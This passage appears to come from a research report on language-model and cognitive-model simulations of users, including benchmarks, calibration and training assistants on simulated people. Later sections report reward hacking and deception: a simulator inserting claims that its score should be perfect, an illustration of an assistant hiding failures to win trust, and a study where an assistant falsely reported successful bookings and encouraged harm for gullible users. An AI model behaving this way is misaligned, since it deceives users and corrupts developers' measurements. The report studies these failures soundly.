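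Newer models have not closed the gap. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested several in October 2026 using the index without its survey part. GPT-5.5 scored 76.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.1 and Claude Opus 5 69.3, while people scored 91.8. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier 76.0 and 92.7, which include the survey, but DeepSeek-V3.1's five remaining scores average 76.4, almost the same as GPT-5.5's.

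An assistant running on GPT-5.5 completed 82–84% of tasks when these three models played the customers. Phan and colleagues compare this with 63.6% when people did, the same figure Zhou and colleagues obtained with a GPT-5.2 assistant. If the human conversations came from that earlier study, part of the gap of about 20 points comes from GPT-5.5 being a better assistant than GPT-5.2.

A language model simulating a user can also draw on knowledge that the user wouldn't have. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examines what happens when an assistant challenges an opinion the user has stated. The rate at which the study's main GPT simulator pushed back varied far less than it did for real users, and the simulator tended to repeat its request instead. Whether it argued depended mostly on whether the assistant was wrong, and it sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed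 to hold. A second GPT simulator and two Claude simulators behaved more like real users. Showing the main simulator examples of real users didn't help, but a prompt that limited the knowledge it was supposed to have did.

### Which customers the simulation represents

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant on the 115 retail tasks and changed only the customer. The assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A difference this large could easily reverse the ranking of two assistants tested with different simulators. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark in which assistants use apps on a person's behalf, found less variation between simulators, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points on its two scores. But simulators can give similar results and still differ from people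 if they share the same habits.

Seshadri and colleagues then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often the assistant succeeded in five attempts with a GPT-4o customer. The simulation underestimated performance on the hardest tasks, where the assistant had never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. It overestimated performance on moderately hard tasks, where the assistant succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and 39.0% with Americans.

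Some of this pattern would appear even with perfect simulated customers, because five attempts are too few to measure difficulty well. An assistant that completes a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so the "0%" group probably included tasks that the assistant can sometimes complete. When the researchers reran the simulation with a slightly different prompt, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another level. Running the original simulation again on the same tasks would show how much of the miscalibration is real.

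That objection doesn't explain the differences between groups of people, who all drew from the same 18 tasks. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was largest for AAVE speakers and Indians, at 18.9 points each, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. Among Americans aged 55 and over, the assistant's success rate was 52.1% for Standard American English and 33.4% for AAVE, although only 22 people were in the older AAVE group. A company that tested its assistant only on simulated customers would have missed these disparities.

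Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the human failures and 40% of the simulated ones. The human participants misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. Real customers sometimes misunderstand an assistant's questions or answer only part of them, but the participants in both studies were acting from a script, and someone returning their own air purifier is unlikely to misread what they want. Success rates with hired participants may therefore underestimate how well an assistant would serve real customers, and the role-play may explain part of the apparent inflation in simulated results.

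### Asking for a more realistic customer

The easiest fix to try is a better prompt. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write one that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people, and signs of emotion became rarer when they should have become more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

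Seshadri and colleagues had mixed results with narrower instructions. Telling the simulated customer to be polite only once or twice per conversation reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indians, but raised it by 2.4 for Standard American English speakers. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indians by 7.9 points, while the Kenyan equivalent raised the error for Kenyans by 8.6. A developer would need data from people in those groups to know which prompts help.

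More varied personas can still reveal weaknesses in an assistant. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz et al., 2026) used simulated patients with different levels of health literacy to test a program that helps choose antidepressants. The program's first guess at the medical concept a patient meant was right 81.9% of the time for simulated patients with proficient literacy and 47.6% for those with limited literacy. Human annotators confirmed that the simulated patients mostly expressed their assigned profiles, but this doesn't show that real patients with limited health literacy talk this way. The result is a good reason to test the program with such patients, though it can't reliably predict how well the program will work for them.

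### Training a model to be a customer

A more ambitious fix is to train a language model on human behaviour from an early stage. For *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled 21.4 million interactions from 62 public sources, including online discussions, role-play and psychology experiments. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on this data, used reinforcement learning to create a specialist model for each of 23 simulation tasks, and then trained a single model, OSim-8B, on the specialists' best responses.

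OSim-8B's training data included no customer service with tools, so τ-bench tested how well it predicts customers in a setting it wasn't trained on. It scored 75.4 on the User-Sim Index, close to the best earlier simulator and 4 points above an ordinary assistant model of the same size and family. Its score for reaction to errors was 93.2, against 93.5 for people. But its calibration error was 0.255, more than twice DeepSeek-V3.1's, so the assistant's success rates with OSim-8B were far from those with people. Matching how often customers complain evidently does little to make the simulated requests as hard to handle as real ones.

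During training, the simulator also learned to exploit its judges, a small-scale version of simulator exploitation. In some tasks, a language model judged how human the simulator's behaviour was, and the simulator learned to insert remarks into the dialogue claiming that its relationship score should be perfect. It did this in 20–25% of cases until the researchers added a penalty. When judges instead deducted points for mistakes, the simulator shortened its replies to phrases like "I'm fine", which leave little room for mistakes.

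Phan and colleagues took a similar approach with MIMESIS, but added people's own reports of why they had sent each message and how they felt about the reply. They also trained it to show 13 habits of real users, such as changing the requirements midway or not answering a question. The 9-billion-parameter version scored 80.2 on the five-part index, and OSim-8B scored 80.4 in the same test. OSim-8B averaged 76.4 on the same five parts in the original OdysSim evaluation, so the change of set-up moved its score by 4 points, more than the gap between many of the models.

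MIMESIS had the lowest calibration error, 0.069. This would be the most useful improvement for estimating success rates, but it depends on the human success rate of 63.6%. If those people used an older assistant, a simulator that gives a newer one the same success rate may be harder to serve than people are. MIMESIS's communication style remained far from human, scoring 51.8 against 87.4 for people. In a separate test on maths tutoring and document writing, a judge model could tell MIMESIS from a person about 89% of the time.

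*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) tries to add variety by giving each simulated customer a numerical profile. On a successor to τ-bench, these customers were harder to distinguish from people than customers without a persona, which a judge model almost always recognised as simulated. This result does not show whether such trained users are also better for training an assistant.

### Checking the measures

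A simulated customer also has to follow its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) examined conversations from τ-bench tasks and found that the customer had broken its instructions in nearly a quarter of the conversations the assistant passed. The most common kind of violation hardly affected the assistant's score, so a developer looking only at scores would miss it.

A different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), tested the measures of realism themselves in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They introduced ten kinds of fault into simulated users, such as changing their goals, making them stop early or telling them to approve broken work, and checked whether existing measures scored the faulty users lower. The conversations came from sessions in which people had asked an assistant to build things such as web apps and games. Three existing sets of measures each detected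 only five or six of the ten faults, and their combined scores favoured the users that approved broken work.

The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index was only slightly better than guessing at separating normal from spoiled groups of users on the five faults for which it was tested. It scored between 0.55 and 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when every conversation in the spoiled group had the fault. The index was designed for customer service, so it might do better there, but a count of polite words is unlikely to show that a customer has accepted the wrong product.

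Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' measures detected all ten faults, but they had designed both the faults and the measures, and they counted a fault as detected if any one measure fell. Some measures rose when they should have fallen. For example, the normal simulated users talked for longer than real ones, so cutting their conversations short made them look more realistic.

The team then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. One ranked assistants most like real users did, but a different one behaved most like those users. Someone choosing between two assistants could reasonably prefer the first, while someone trying to find when customers give up would need the second.

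## Cognitive models and language models compared on the same human behaviour

The customer-service studies measured how much language models' behaviour differs from people's, but they included no cognitive model, so they can't show whether one would have come closer. To find out, researchers have to test both kinds of model against the same human data. Psychologists ran contests like this between their own theories long before language models could be included.

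### A competition between theories

In *A choice prediction competition* (2010), Ido Erev, Eyal Ert, Alvin Roth and colleagues describe three contests to predict people's choices between a safe payoff and a gamble. They drew two sets of problems from the same distribution and ran experiments on both. They then published people's choices on the first set and challenged other researchers to predict the choices on the second. Entrants could tune their models on the first set but were scored only on the second, so the contests measured prediction rather than fit.

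An ACT-R model by Terrence Stewart, Robert West and Christian Lebiere won the contest on repeated choices, in which people learned the payoffs from feedback. When people read the odds and chose once, a variant of prospect theory, which describes how people weigh stated gains, losses and probabilities, made the best predictions. A memory model has little to base predictions on until there are outcomes to remember. The same limit probably applies to modelling someone who has read about an assistant's error rate but never used the assistant.

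### Predicting paths through a maze

Nguyen, Jamale and Gonzalez (2024), in *Predicting and Understanding Human Action Decisions*, compared an IBL model with two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 70B. The human participants played 40 rounds in the same 10-by-10 maze, looking for the most valuable of four targets. A round ended when the player reached a target or took 31 steps. Players lost 0.01 points for each step and 0.05 for each collision with an obstacle. In the complex mazes, a less valuable target was much closer to the start than the best one.

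In one experiment, 206 people saw the whole grid, and in the other, 194 people saw only the square they were on. Before each round, the models received the player's earlier paths and results and predicted the next path. The language models, but not the IBL model, also received a description of the rules. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which target the player collected.

| What players saw | Maze | Llama-3 70B | Mistral 7B | IBL |
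|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | Simple | 65.1% | 65.8% | 68.8% |
| Whole grid | Complex | 52.3% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| One square | Simple | 65.2% | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| One square | Complex | 54.2% | 60.2% | 38.2% |

IBL did better than both language models in the first ten rounds, when there was little history to learn from, but they caught up over the later rounds. IBL's worst result by far was in complex mazes that players couldn't see.

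Mistral also predicted the route best in all four conditions. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of the player's path spent on square $i$ and $Q(i)$ is the share the model predicted. This becomes infinite if the player enters any square the model left out. The reported values are finite, so the researchers must have given the empty squares some small value. The description of the measure doesn't mention one, and the size of the gaps between models depends on it.

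The models also differed in how much they explored. In the first ten rounds when the whole grid was visible, IBL spread its visits over fewer targets than people did, while the language models explored about as much as people or slightly more. People were more cautious when they saw one square at a time, and IBL matched that caution better than the language models did. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that IBL captures loss aversion, meaning the tendency to settle for a nearby target to avoid the penalty for more steps.

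The exploration measure is weak evidence for that conclusion. It is the entropy of a player's visits, which is zero for anyone who always goes to the same target, whether that is the nearest or the best. Players may also settle for a nearby target because they haven't found a better one. A more direct test would count how often people and models pass up a distant target already revealed to be more valuable.

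Two other details make the comparison hard to interpret. Someone who has found a good target will probably return to it, so simply predicting the same target as last time might have done well, but the paper doesn't report a score for that rule. The paper also gives IBL's default decay as 0.25 and its default noise as 0.5, although the usual defaults are 0.5 for decay and 0.25 for noise. If the researchers used the printed values, their model forgot more slowly and behaved more randomly than a standard IBL model.

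Both language models are very old, and neither was trained specifically on human choices. The study is still useful evidence that a small general-purpose model could compete with a theory of memory once it was given enough of a person's behaviour.

### A language model trained on psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on human choices and called the result Centaur. To make the training data, they rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions and everything each participant saw and did. The dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in tasks that involve gambling, memory, categorisation and planning.

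The fine-tuning left Llama's original weights unchanged and added a small correction to its layers. If a layer multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix $W$, the corrected layer computes

$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are narrow matrices that share an inner dimension of 8, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs, $W$ holds about 67 million numbers and the two narrow matrices hold about 131,000 together. Over the whole model, the new weights came to 0.15% of the original number. Training adjusted them only to predict the human responses, and ignored how well the model predicted the rest of the text.

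For the main test, Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants in each experiment. They then tested on experiments that were not in the training data. One was a planning task with a story about magic carpets; Centaur had been trained on a version with a story about spaceships. Another, Maggie's farm, had three options, while the most similar training experiment had two. The table converts the reported scores into the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model gave to what people chose.

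| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |

Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the specialised models did in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues had such a model for comparison. It also predicted people's answers to logic questions better than Llama did, although its training data excluded logical reasoning.

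The comparison favours Centaur in one respect, because each cognitive model used a single set of parameters for everyone, estimated from the training participants. Centaur predicts each choice using the person's earlier ones, so it can adjust to someone who is unusually cautious or impatient. A cognitive model with shared parameters updates what the person has learned, but keeps the same learning rate and risk preference for everyone. The cognitive model was at a particular disadvantage in the three-option test because its parameters came from a two-option task. It scored barely above the 33% expected from random guessing.

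Of the 14 cognitive and statistical baselines, the main text names prospect theory, several reinforcement learning models and the generalized context model, which classifies things by their similarity to remembered examples. It doesn't mention an ACT-R or IBL model, so the results don't show that Centaur would beat the models in this report.

Psych-101 also has limits as a source of simulated users. Its participants come mostly from Western, educated and rich populations, and its text leaves out their age, personality and income. Nearly all of its data are choices made in laboratory tasks. To have Centaur simulate someone using an assistant, a developer would first have to turn the situation into something like a psychology experiment with labelled options.

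### What Centaur learns from a person's earlier choices

Entrants in *A choice prediction competition* had to predict choices without access to any of them. Centaur's input, by contrast, includes every choice before the one it is predicting. Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in those earlier choices.

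Suppose someone chooses between two buttons and repeats the previous choice 80% of the time. A program that knows only this habit gives the person's choices a typical probability of 61%, because

$$e^{\,0.8\ln 0.8 \,+\, 0.2\ln 0.2} \approx 0.61$$

That is higher than the cognitive models' average of 57%, and the program has no information about what the buttons do. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur still predicted better than cognitive models when they removed the psychological task from its input. On other tasks, where they removed the history of choices instead, Centaur did worse than the cognitive models.

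*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports three tests on the four tasks where Centaur had matched people best. Centaur still matched people better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks when the instructions were removed, and on all four when they were replaced with a misleading instruction to choose the letter J every time. When everything except the choices was removed, it did better than the cognitive models on two of the four.

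Centaur did predict significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was making some use of the task description. The misleading instruction to always press J is also a weaker test than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict a person's choices, and the history it was given showed someone who did not always press J, so ignoring the instruction was correct.

The results still matter for simulating users, because a simulation is meant to show what happens when something changes. If a developer rewrites an assistant's warning and the simulated user's predicted choices hardly change, the wording may not matter, or the model may mostly be continuing a pattern. To tell which, researchers could give two groups of people different versions of an instruction and check whether Centaur predicts the difference between the groups.

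A non-exhaustive search found no published reply from Binz and colleagues to these tests. Their original paper contains some evidence that Centaur does more than continue sequences. In one experiment, participants predicted either other people's moves in economic games or the moves of an artificial player with matched statistics. People were worse at predicting the artificial player, and so was Centaur, which was right 64% of the time about humans and 35% about the artificial player.

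Binz and colleagues also let Centaur run without human choices to follow. In a game with two slot machines it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8, and it explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In the planning task it reproduced the range of strategies that people use, not only the average. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025), which tested Centaur against Llama and specialised cognitive models, concluded that Centaur's own behaviour diverges systematically from people's even though it predicts their next choices well. This divergence is the more serious problem for testing an unreleased assistant, because there are no real users whose choices could correct the simulation.

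### Prediction without a theory

Outside researchers disagree about what Centaur has achieved. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, called it "pretty impressive" in the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*. *Centaur: A model without a theory* values Psych-101 as a resource for training and testing language models but is less positive about Centaur, which its title calls "a model without a theory". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs doesn't show that a model shares their mental processes.

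Binz and colleagues could predict brain scans of people doing the planning task better from Centaur's internal activity than from Llama's. This shows that fine-tuning added information related to what the brain was doing, but not that Centaur uses the information the way the brain does. A developer also can't directly lower Centaur's memory for bad advice, as they could by changing the decay setting in an IBL model.

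Centaur can, however, help researchers write a model they can understand. Binz and colleagues tried this with data from an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of different reliability. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices in words. Its proposed explanation was that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Written as a formula, this rule explained the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but not as well as Centaur.

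The researchers then looked at the ten choices where Centaur had the largest advantage over the rule. In all of them, the person had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So they replaced the strict rule with a mixture, in which the weights on the four ratings are

$$w = \sigma\,(1,\ 0.5,\ 0.25,\ 0.125) + (1-\sigma)\,(1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1)$$

Suppose only the most reliable expert likes product A, while the second and third experts like product B. A scores 1 for any $\sigma$, and B scores $2 - 1.25\sigma$. People with $\sigma$ above 0.8 therefore tend to choose A, and people below 0.8 tend to choose B.

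The mixture has two adjustable parameters and Centaur has 70 billion, but they scored about the same on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters (71.7 for the mixture and 72.5 for Centaur, where lower is better). The researchers found the formula by inspecting the same choices they scored it on, so new participants would be a fairer test. If the result holds up, a similar search could improve the IBL models of attackers and students in earlier cases by identifying choices that a language model predicts correctly and the theory does not.

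### Giving an IBL model emails to remember

An IBL model needs someone to describe each situation as a list of features, which is easy for a slot machine but hard for an email. Malloy and Gonzalez (2024), in *Applying Generative Artificial Intelligence to cognitive models of decision making*, used generative models to produce these lists.

In their most realistic test, people judged whether emails were phishing attempts. The ordinary IBL model stored six features that experts had coded by hand, such as urgent language, a request for passwords and a link that didn't match its text. The new version gave each email to an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into a vector of 1,536 numbers. The similarity between two emails is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

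$$S = \frac{z \cdot z'}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z'\rVert}$$

and this number goes into the partial-matching term of IBL's activation equation. The rest of the model works as before.

Suppose a new email has a similarity of 0.9 to a remembered phishing message and 0.7 to a remembered safe one, and both memories are equally old. With the standard settings, including a mismatch penalty of 1, the phishing memory counts 1.8 times as much as the safe one. If the penalty is raised to 5, it counts 17 times as much. A language model can spare the modeller from choosing features, but the modeller still has to decide how much a difference in similarity should matter.

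Malloy and Gonzalez also added a small neural network that estimates the value of each choice from the same vector. They trained it to reproduce the IBL model's estimates rather than the participants' behaviour. Their full model, GINGER, gives equal weight to the network and to the IBL model with generated features.

The study compared four versions: ordinary IBL, IBL with generated features, the network, and GINGER. Besides the emails, it used two tasks in which people learned which shape, colour or texture was most likely to earn a reward. For these tasks, a different generative model compressed each picture into nine numbers.

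When the rewarded feature changed every 20–25 trials, the network and GINGER were closest to people because they learned faster. In the other visual task, people had to transfer what they had learned about shapes to more complicated pictures. The generated features helped with this, and GINGER was again the closest overall. GINGER was also the closest on the emails. The 224 participants recognised one type of email much more accurately than the other, and all the models had trouble reproducing that difference.

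The researchers left the IBL parameters at their default values, so these results are closer to predictions than most. But GINGER's advantage on emails may come partly from averaging. The network learned to classify emails more accurately than people, while the two IBL versions learned too slowly. Averaging a model that is too accurate with one that is not accurate enough would bring the score closer to people's, even if neither model learns as they do. Comparing which emails fooled people and which fooled the models would be more informative than comparing their accuracy.

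For simulated users, the main benefit is that an IBL model can now remember ordinary text. It could store an assistant's answers without anyone coding them by hand, then lower its trust in a new answer when it recalls similar ones that turned out badly.

### COGENT and the cost of extra calls

In Malloy and Gonzalez's model, IBL's equations determine what the simulated person remembers, and the generative model supplies the material. COGENT, the simulator of desktop users described earlier, has a layout based on ACT-R, but a language model, GPT-5.4, carries out most of the steps.

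Each cycle begins with a screenshot. A perception step picks out the regions the user notices, a retrieval step selects relevant items from stored memory, and a comprehension step interprets the situation. Next, one step checks whether the task is finished, an appraisal step updates states such as frustration, and another step decides whether to carry on, rest, ask for help or give up. The next step proposes several actions and chooses one. Only the last step, which moves the mouse or presses the keys, receives the original screenshot again, and it may use the image only to locate the chosen target.

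This lets researchers change what a simulated user knows. In one pair of runs, the user had to open the file manager from an unfamiliar row of icons. With an empty memory, it made five wrong clicks before finding it. When Chi and colleagues gave it a description of the icons and the procedure for opening one, it succeeded on its first click.

COGENT does not use ACT-R's equations, so it has no activation that rises with practice and fades with time, and no utility that changes with reward. Instead, a language model selects the relevant memories, and it may have information that the simulated user's memory doesn't contain. ACT-R's evidence about how fast people forget therefore doesn't support COGENT's predictions, and a developer can't use COGENT to calculate how long a user will remember an assistant's mistake.

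COGENT matched 59.8% of recorded actions, against 53.7% for a prompted language model, but its structure may not account for the whole difference. COGENT calls the language model several times for each action, and extra calls alone can improve a prediction. Chi and colleagues therefore added a baseline that takes a majority vote over five independent proposals from the prompted model, which makes the number of calls roughly equal.

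They ran this baseline only on a different benchmark, in which the simulators carried out 43 Windows tasks themselves. The table compares the results with recordings of people who completed the same tasks. Sequence distance is the share of actions that would have to change to turn one sequence into another, ignoring any leftover actions when one sequence is longer. Action-mix distance compares how often each type of action occurs, such as clicking, scrolling or typing. On both measures, a lower value means the simulator behaved more like people.

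| Simulator | Sequence distance | Action-mix distance |
|---|---|---|
| COGENT | 0.511 | 0.272 |
| Prompted user, five votes | 0.532 | 0.389 |
| Prompted user, one call | 0.612 | 0.418 |

Voting alone closed about four fifths of the gap in sequence distance, and the remaining difference from COGENT was not statistically significant. COGENT kept its advantage in the mix of actions. So the architecture seems to make the simulated user click, scroll and type in more human proportions, but most of its apparent advantage in ordering those actions may come from extra computation. Nobody has run the voting baseline on the test that produced the 59.8%, and extra computation could account for some of the six-point gain there too.

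All three simulators were also much further from people than people were from one another, whose average sequence distance was 0.344.

Chi and colleagues then tested COGENT with parts removed. Clearing its working memory between steps made no significant difference (56.9% of actions matched, against 57.3% for the full version in this test). The test couldn't reveal much about the long-term memory and emotion steps, because the simulated users began with no stored memories or emotional states. Removing the check on whether the previous action had worked had a larger effect, lowering the match to 53.6%, and nearly half of the lost matches were decisions to stop.

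COGENT's internal states need more work before they can be relied on. The correlations between states such as effort and frustration differed in size from people's by 0.40 on average, a large gap on a scale from −1 to 1. People switched less between mouse and keyboard when they felt more time pressure, whereas COGENT tended to switch slightly more, though its effect was too weak to distinguish from zero. These results come from a single run, so repeated runs might look better or worse.

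A hybrid can also take its structure from a theory other than ACT-R. Li, Narang and colleagues (2026), in *SimAI*, simulate psychotherapy patients with a network of causes. For example, anxiety might lead a patient to avoid talking about a problem, and the avoidance might then deepen the anxiety. One language model builds the network from a short description of the patient, and a second speaks as the patient. During training, the first model tries to reconstruct the network from the conversation, and the second earns a higher reward when the reconstruction is accurate.

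Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and rated SimAI more authentic on average than the other patient simulators. However, the reward measures whether the conversation expresses the network, and another language model generated the training networks. Reconstructing a network accurately can't show that a real patient's anxiety works that way. Li and colleagues would need to follow real patients over several conversations to find out.

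### Must an assistant think like the person it helps?

These comparisons bear on a dispute about whether AI assistants should themselves emulate human cognition. *Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation* is a reply to an article by Gonzalez and Heidari. According to the reply, Gonzalez and Heidari propose that AI must emulate human cognitive processes to complement people in decisions that unfold over time. They call such systems cognitive AI and contrast them with systems that learn from data.

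The reply objects that this contrast makes little practical difference, because models trained on human behaviour already pick up humanlike regularities without a theory. It also argues that if human thinking is noisy and biased, a good partner should compensate for those faults rather than share them. It recommends dividing the work according to who is better at it, communicating uncertainty clearly, and modelling only the features of the user that matter for the task. It would judge an assistant by how well the person and the assistant do together.

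Centaur gives the first objection some support, since it was built without a theory of memory and still predicted people better than specialised models did. But the tests with altered instructions suggest that a model trained on behaviour can predict correctly for reasons that won't carry over to a new assistant. In the maze study, IBL also predicted players better in the early rounds, when an assistant knows least about its user.

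The second objection is convincing about how an assistant should act. A program that reminds people to take their medicine should account for how quickly they forget without being forgetful itself. But Gonzalez and Heidari's proposal may not require the assistant to share its user's weaknesses, since an assistant can use a model of human memory solely to predict the user's behaviour. *Toward Complementary Intelligence* takes a similar position. It calls for AI that extends human thinking, and describes four ways to combine cognitive models with machine learning: aligning their representations, having a language model translate goals into a form the cognitive model can use, training AI systems on humanlike data from cognitive models, and letting both adapt to each other over time.

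The remaining, narrower disagreement is whether the model of the user has to follow human mental processes or only predict what the user will do. The vocabulary schedulers are the best evidence so far, because real learners used them. Pavlik and Anderson's scheduler used ACT-R's memory equations, while Eglington and Pavlik's used a regression. Both beat conventional schedules, but no experiment has randomly assigned learners to one or the other.

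## What happens when assistants are trained on simulated users

When a developer tests a finished assistant on a simulated person, the result is wrong by however much the simulation misjudges that one assistant. Training is riskier because the assistant keeps changing in whatever direction raises its score. The score of an assistant $a$ has two parts:

$$\text{simulated score}(a) = \text{real usefulness}(a) + \text{error}(a)$$

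Training favors the highest simulated score, whether the points come from real quality or from the simulation's errors, so it tends to find assistants that the simulation overrates. In the earlier example of equally good tutoring policies, the top scorer among 20 looked about 9 points better than it was. The top scorer among a thousand such policies would look about 16 points better than it was, and among a million, about 24. Training doesn't pick from a random sample of assistants, but it does try many small changes and keep the ones that score well.

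### Winning over a simulated user

In the first section's worked example, advice had earned an IBL user 10 twice and 0 once. If the failure was the most recent result, the user valued the advice at 5.47, so it refused and worked alone for 6. The value rose to 6.80 if a success was most recent, and the user accepted.

As an illustration, not an experimental finding, suppose a developer rewards the assistant whenever this user accepts. The assistant may not be able to improve its advice, but if it can choose when to speak up, it can save an easy question for just before it needs the user to accept. In the version of the example with noisy memory, putting a success last raises acceptance from about 36% to about 72%.

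After a failure, the assistant can also say nothing for two steps while the user's memory of it fades, which brings the value the user places on its advice back up to 6.11. It can recover faster by following the failure with a safe suggestion on a different kind of task. If that suggestion earns the user 10 and the two tasks have a similarity of 0.5, the user values the advice at 6.98 one step later. The most effective trick is to hide the failure, because a user who remembers only successes values the advice at 10.

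The training reward is the same whether the assistant has learned to manipulate real people, who respond as the simulated users do, or has only learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator, in which case its higher score won't carry over to real people. Accepting may be the right choice here, since the advice has earned 6.67 on average, but the assistant would have the same reason to arrange the order if its next piece of advice were likely to fail.

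A technical setting can also affect what the assistant learns. At PyIBL's default temperature, a simulated user without memory noise accepts the advice even right after the failure, so the assistant gains nothing by changing the order.

### Learning to cook with an imitation of a person

Researchers were training AI systems on simulated people well before chatbots became common. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it as often as they can. Programs had recently reached expert level at Go and StarCraft through self-play, or practising against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues expected this method to fail when the other player was a partner rather than an opponent.

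In a competitive game, a person's mistakes can only help a program that plans for a perfect opponent. In one small example, the program expects 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, the same kind of program may expect 8 points from working with a perfect partner and get 1 when the partner turns the wrong way.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, split the recordings in half, and trained an imitation model on each half. They used one model as the partner in training and the other as a stand-in for a new person in testing. Programs trained by self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves but far worse with the test model, while programs trained with the imitation partner did much better with it. The pattern was the same but weaker with real people, where the program trained with the imitation partner scored higher in most kitchens,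 significantly so in some.

Training with the imitation model still produced a better teammate, even though the model predicted the real players much less accurately than it predicted the test model. An inaccurate simulated person can therefore be worth training on if the alternative is to assume that people play like the program. But when the researchers gave an imitation model to a planner that computed nearly optimal moves by assuming the model was correct, the planner sometimes got stuck and did much worse than with the right model.

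### Rewarding the assistant for approval

The two cooks in Overcooked share a goal, but an assistant's goal can differ from its user's when the user's rating is the reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The same model simulated the ratings, except in conversations about whether to try something harmful, where GPT-4o-mini provided them.

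In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. This is the same strategy as keeping a failure out of the IBL user's memory. In therapy-like conversations, the assistant learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users wanted to hear it, although the original model had safety training and had rarely done this.

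The researchers built these weaknesses into the simulated users, so the results show what an assistant learns to do when users have a weakness, not how common the weakness is in people. Williams and colleagues partly answered this objection by making only some of the therapy users gullible. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the assistant learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. But each user had a background story written to suggest either dependence on the chatbot or independence, which gave the assistant a strong clue, and real vulnerable users may be harder to recognise.

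Two attempted fixes worked poorly. Adding safety examples throughout training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the assistant's results on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using a language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Later work tries to fix the simulated users. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that uncalibrated simulators often agree with the assistant's mistakes, which the assistant can learn to exploit during training. It proposes training the simulator too, so that it behaves more like real users. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that researchers have moved from cooperative simulated users to vague, emotional and persona-driven ones, and have added reward models to judge how assistants handle each new kind of behaviour.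 These reward models may make training more realistic, but each has its own errors that an assistant can exploit.

### A rising reward and a falling score

A developer could try to prevent such manipulation by rewarding the result and ignoring the user's opinion. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained customer-service assistants this way, by comparing the final database with the correct one. The simulated customer still affected the reward through what it told the assistant and when.

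To look for simulator exploitation, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter assistant with two versions of the same customer, both simulated by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. The versions differed in sampling temperature, which controls how much a language model's wording varies and is unrelated to the recall temperature in IBL. The customer's replies were nearly the same each time at 0.1 but varied at 1.0.

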